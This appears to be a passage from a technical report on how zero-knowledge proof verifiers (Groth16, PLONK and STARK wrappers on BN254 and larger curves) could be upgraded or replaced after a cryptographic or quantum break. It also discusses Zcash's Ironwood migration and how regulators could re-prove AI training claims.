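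During the wait, anyone can challenge a false result with a contradictory proof. If the same verifier accepts two contradictory proofs, the contracts disable that verifier for everyone until Base upgrades or reconfigures the system. This is a sensible reason to disable it, because at least one of the proofs must be false.

A regulator could use the same alarm for training claims. If the training program is deterministic, two accepted proofs that give different fingerprints for the same program and data would show that the proof system had failed. Base's waiting period would help much less, because outsiders can't repeat a training run on private data the way anyone can recalculate Base's results from public transactions.

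Base's two proofs also share a weakness. Before the hardware can sign results, someone has to register its key with a RISC Zero proof that the hardware is genuine. An attacker who broke BN254 could forge that proof as well as the SP1 proof. The second proof would then add protection only because the attacker would also need help from the people who control Base's registry.

Boundless, a network for producing zero-knowledge proofs, describes a stricter rule for Wormhole, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. Applications can require both a set of signatures from Wormhole and a RISC Zero proof before a transfer goes through. Under this rule, breaking the wrapper alone would not be enough to steal tokens.

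Requiring both makes honest claims fail more often. If each system is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, at least one is unavailable almost 2 per cent of the time. A few hours' delay is probably acceptable for a contract that releases payment for a fine-tuning job, but it may not be for a chip that must approve every stage of a training run.

### Moving to a larger curve

BLS12-381 is the obvious candidate for a larger curve, because Ethereum has had built-in operations for it since the Pectra upgrade. A pairing check uses 37,700 gas plus 32,600 per pairing, and multiplying a point uses 12,000. With four pairings, five public inputs and the other charges from the earlier calculation, a Groth16 verification uses about 259,000 gas, only 9 per cent more than on BN254.

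BW6-761 is a much larger curve. The table compares the three curves, using the reported N/3 attack for the security figures and Luo and colleagues' formula for the number of logical qubits.

| | BN254 | BLS12-381 | BW6-761 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 proof | 256 bytes | 384 bytes | 576 bytes |
| Gas to verify | 238,000 | 259,000 | no built-in operation |
| Security if N/3 is correct | 85 bits | 85 bits | 126 bits |
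| Logical qubits for a quantum attack | 823 | 1,210 | 2,356 |

BLS12-381 would therefore help only if the new weakness in BN254 comes from its smaller field. BW6-761 would restore a comfortable margin against an N/3 attack, but an Ethereum contract would have to do all the curve arithmetic itself, which would remove much of the wrapper's cost advantage.

Neither curve gives lasting protection against quantum computers. Attacking BW6-761 takes less than three times as many logical qubits as attacking BN254. The arithmetic for each point addition grows roughly with the square of the prime's length, and the attack on BW6-761 needs about 1.5 times as many additions, so an attack that takes 18 minutes on BN254 would take around four hours on BW6-761.

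Changing the curve is also a large job for the zkVM's developers. The circuit would work modulo a different prime, so they would need a new version of Poseidon for the last STARK and a new wrapper circuit, and they would have to run both phases of the ceremony again. For an application on Ethereum, BLS12-381 is a reasonable stopgap if the developers are already rebuilding the wrapper, but it isn't worth a long delay in moving away from elliptic curves.

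### Which systems can change

Renz's June 2026 analysis classifies proof systems by what a break does to them and by how easily their operators can respond. According to *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*, he distinguishes systems whose broken part can be replaced, systems in which it is fused into the rest, and systems that lose only some of their security margin, which longer hashes or more checks can restore. He also distinguishes deployments that are ready for an upgrade, constrained by the need for coordination, or blocked because nobody has the power to change them.

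Renz classified Zcash's Sapling pool himself. The other rows apply his scheme to cases from earlier sections.

| System | Effect of a quantum attack | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's server that checks STARKs | smaller security margin | ready |
| Rollup with a PLONK verifier and KZG commitments | replaceable part | ready or constrained |
| Zcash's Sapling pool, which uses Groth16 | fused part | constrained |
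| Tornado Cash, which uses Groth16 | fused part | blocked |

Renz calls Sapling's combination "total collapse". Tornado Cash is in a worse position because nobody can change its contracts, even by agreement, so its users can only withdraw. Any ether whose owners have lost their secret notes will stay in the contracts, where the first person to forge a proof could take it.

PLONK with KZG is easier to convert than Groth16 because it uses the curve only for its polynomial commitments. The gates and the checks on shared values don't depend on the commitment scheme, so engineers can replace KZG with FRI or WHIR and keep the same circuit. They still have to write and audit a new prover and verifier.

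Groth16 has no such separate step. Only the pairing and the setup points keep the prover's values consistent, so without them engineers need a different proof system.

This difference matters less for a wrapped STARK, however. Replacing KZG with FRI would turn SP1's PLONK wrapper into another hash-based proof, probably about as large as the STARK inside it, so the developers might as well publish the STARK. A Groth16 wrapper is also easier to abandon than Groth16 in Sapling, because the inner proof already contains the claim about the program. The main difficulty is paying for the larger proof, or changing a contract that accepts only the wrapped proof.

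### Rules for replacing a verifier

A contract can avoid depending on one permanent verifier by calling a router, a second contract that passes each proof to the right verifier. RISC Zero's *On-Chain Verifier Upgrade and Deprecation* offers application developers three options:

- They can call a fixed verifier directly. Nobody can alter it or shut it down, even after someone finds a flaw.
- They can put an emergency stop in front of it. A chosen guardian can use the stop to disable the verifier permanently.
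- They can use a router, whose administrator can add and remove verifiers.

RISC Zero recommends the router for most applications. Like Tornado Cash, an application cannot switch to a new verifier if it calls the fixed verifier and has no way to change the address it calls.

Adding a verifier should take longer than disabling one. Someone who can add a verifier can add one that accepts every proof, so RISC Zero imposes a waiting period that gives applications time to react. Disabling a verifier doesn't let false proofs through, so the guardian can do it immediately. Once the administrator has removed a verifier from the router, nobody can reuse its identifier for another verifier.

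Fast removal can also do harm. In sample code on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site, the owner can pause a type of proof in an emergency but must wait before revoking an old verifier version. The delay protects users if someone takes over the owner's account and tries to revoke all the old versions at once. The code also imposes a 24-hour delay on new verifiers.

RISC Zero's emergency stop also has a "circuit breaker", which someone can trigger by proving that the proof system has a critical vulnerability. This could help if an honest researcher finds the flaw first, but a thief would have no reason to trigger it before stealing the money.

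Administrators' accounts on Ethereum normally depend on elliptic-curve signatures too. Succinct's *What Google's Quantum Paper Means for Crypto* warns that a quantum attacker who recovers an administrator's key could pause contracts or rewrite their logic. A replaceable verifier therefore needs several administrators and a waiting period long enough for users to leave. Even with these protections, the operators should replace the verifier before anyone can break the administrators' keys.

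#### An end date for the old key

A router that still accepts old proofs follows the "either" rule from the table above. Succinct's *Contract Addresses* lists SP1 5 and SP1 6.1.0 as supported versions. Succinct's router, which it calls the gateway, chooses the verifier by the proof's version. A forger with the version 5 setup secret could put a version 6 program's key into a false proof and send it through the older verifier.

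Even if all its own proofs come from version 6, an application that uses the gateway probably also relies on SP1's earlier ceremony, for which L2BEAT listed only seven contributors. The application can avoid this by calling the verifier for version 6.1.0 directly, but then Succinct can't protect it by freezing a faulty verifier.

The transition period that Renz recommends therefore needs an end date for the old verifier. Until then, both verifiers should check claims with identical public inputs. Ivezic adds that the operators should publish the date in advance and rehearse the switch. For training claims, the regulator should also decide in advance how to treat proofs it has already accepted. A sensible rule would reject new proofs under the old key after the end date, but still recognise older ones if a reliable record shows when the developer filed them.

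Upgradeable rollups can change their verifiers quickly. Scroll received a report of a verifier flaw on 3 November 2026 and registered a repaired verifier a week later, according to EconoTimes' *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs* (2026). Another rollup, zkSync Era, once replaced its entire proof system without restarting its blockchain. Those operators had the power to change the verifier and had replacement software ready, but someone who wants a cheap replacement for Groth16 on Ethereum first needs a suitable proof system.

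#### What RISC Zero and Succinct have announced

Neither company seems to have published a plan or date for replacing its pairing-based wrapper. RISC Zero's upgrade design leaves room for other proof systems, but its example is fflonk, a relative of PLONK that also uses KZG commitments. The documentation for version 3.1 still lists only Groth16 verifiers for Ethereum.

In its response to Google's paper, Succinct acknowledges that many rollups and bridges rely on proofs that a quantum computer could forge, and that migration will be slow. It doesn't say what will replace SP1's wrappers. Both companies have built ways to switch verifiers, which is useful preparation, but their users don't yet know what they will switch to or how much it will cost.

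### Zcash's move to a new pool

Zcash's 2026 migration shows how much coordination a change can take even when the proof system stays the same. After an auditor found the flaw that could have allowed counterfeit coins in the Orchard pool, developers repaired the circuit within days. On 28 July they opened a new pool, Ironwood, and restricted Orchard to withdrawals. The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026) reports that Ironwood uses a slightly modified version of the repaired circuit and the same proof system, Halo 2.

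Five organisations worked on the project, one of them with 14 engineers. People who ran Zcash nodes also had to replace their software. Ivezic says the launch was delayed by a week because exchanges, mining pools and wallet providers asked for more time. Orchard then held about 3.66 million coins, worth $1.7 billion, and their owners had to decide whether to move them. By mid-August the new pool had received about 1.5 million coins, not all of them from Orchard.

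The developers had strong reasons to hurry, since the price of Zcash had fallen by about half after they disclosed the flaw. They also already had a working proof system. Renz estimates that replacing a fused proof system takes three to five years, including audits and the retirement of the old version. That is only his own estimate, and Ironwood is not a test of it, but two months is clearly too optimistic for replacing a fused system.

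Halo 2 needs no trusted setup but still depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, so Ironwood would also fail against a quantum computer. Its new coins include information that should let their owners recover them later through a different procedure, which the developers have only outlined. According to Zcash's specification, a new proof system would not be enough to protect the older pools, because their records of who owns which coins also depend on elliptic curves. An attacker with a quantum computer could still claim coins that never existed.

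Training claims can have the same problem. If the developer committed to the data or model with SHA-256, a new proof can use the old hash. If the developer used Pedersen commitments, as zkLLMPoT does, a break in the curve would let them open the old commitment to a different model. Even a sound new proof would not show which model the developer originally committed to. The developer should add a hash of the same data and weights to a dated record while the curve is still secure.

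### Proving old claims again

If the developer has no STARK for an old claim, they can prove the claim again with a new system, but they need the original witness. Someone recovering Bitcoin with the method that Osuntokun describes needs only the wallet's short secret seed. A training run has a much larger witness. At four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens of training data take up 60 terabytes. The developer also needs the starting weights and all the random choices made during training. They don't have to archive the intermediate states if they can repeat the run exactly, but repeating it takes as much compute as the original training, and the new proof takes far more.

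Some developers won't be able to do this, since they may have gone out of business or been required by a licence or privacy law to delete some of the data. A regulator who expects to need new proofs later would have to require developers to keep the witness from the start, which conflicts with the wish to delete sensitive data.

An archived STARK makes the job much easier. The developer runs the old STARK verifier as a program in the new zkVM and proves that it accepted the archived proof. The STARK is the whole witness, so nobody needs the training data, and the work no longer depends on the length of the training run. The new proof is only as reliable as the old STARK and its verifier, so the program should include any fixes made to that verifier since.

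The same method doesn't work with an archived Groth16 proof after a break. The developer could prove that the old verifier accepts it, but the verifier would also accept a forgery.
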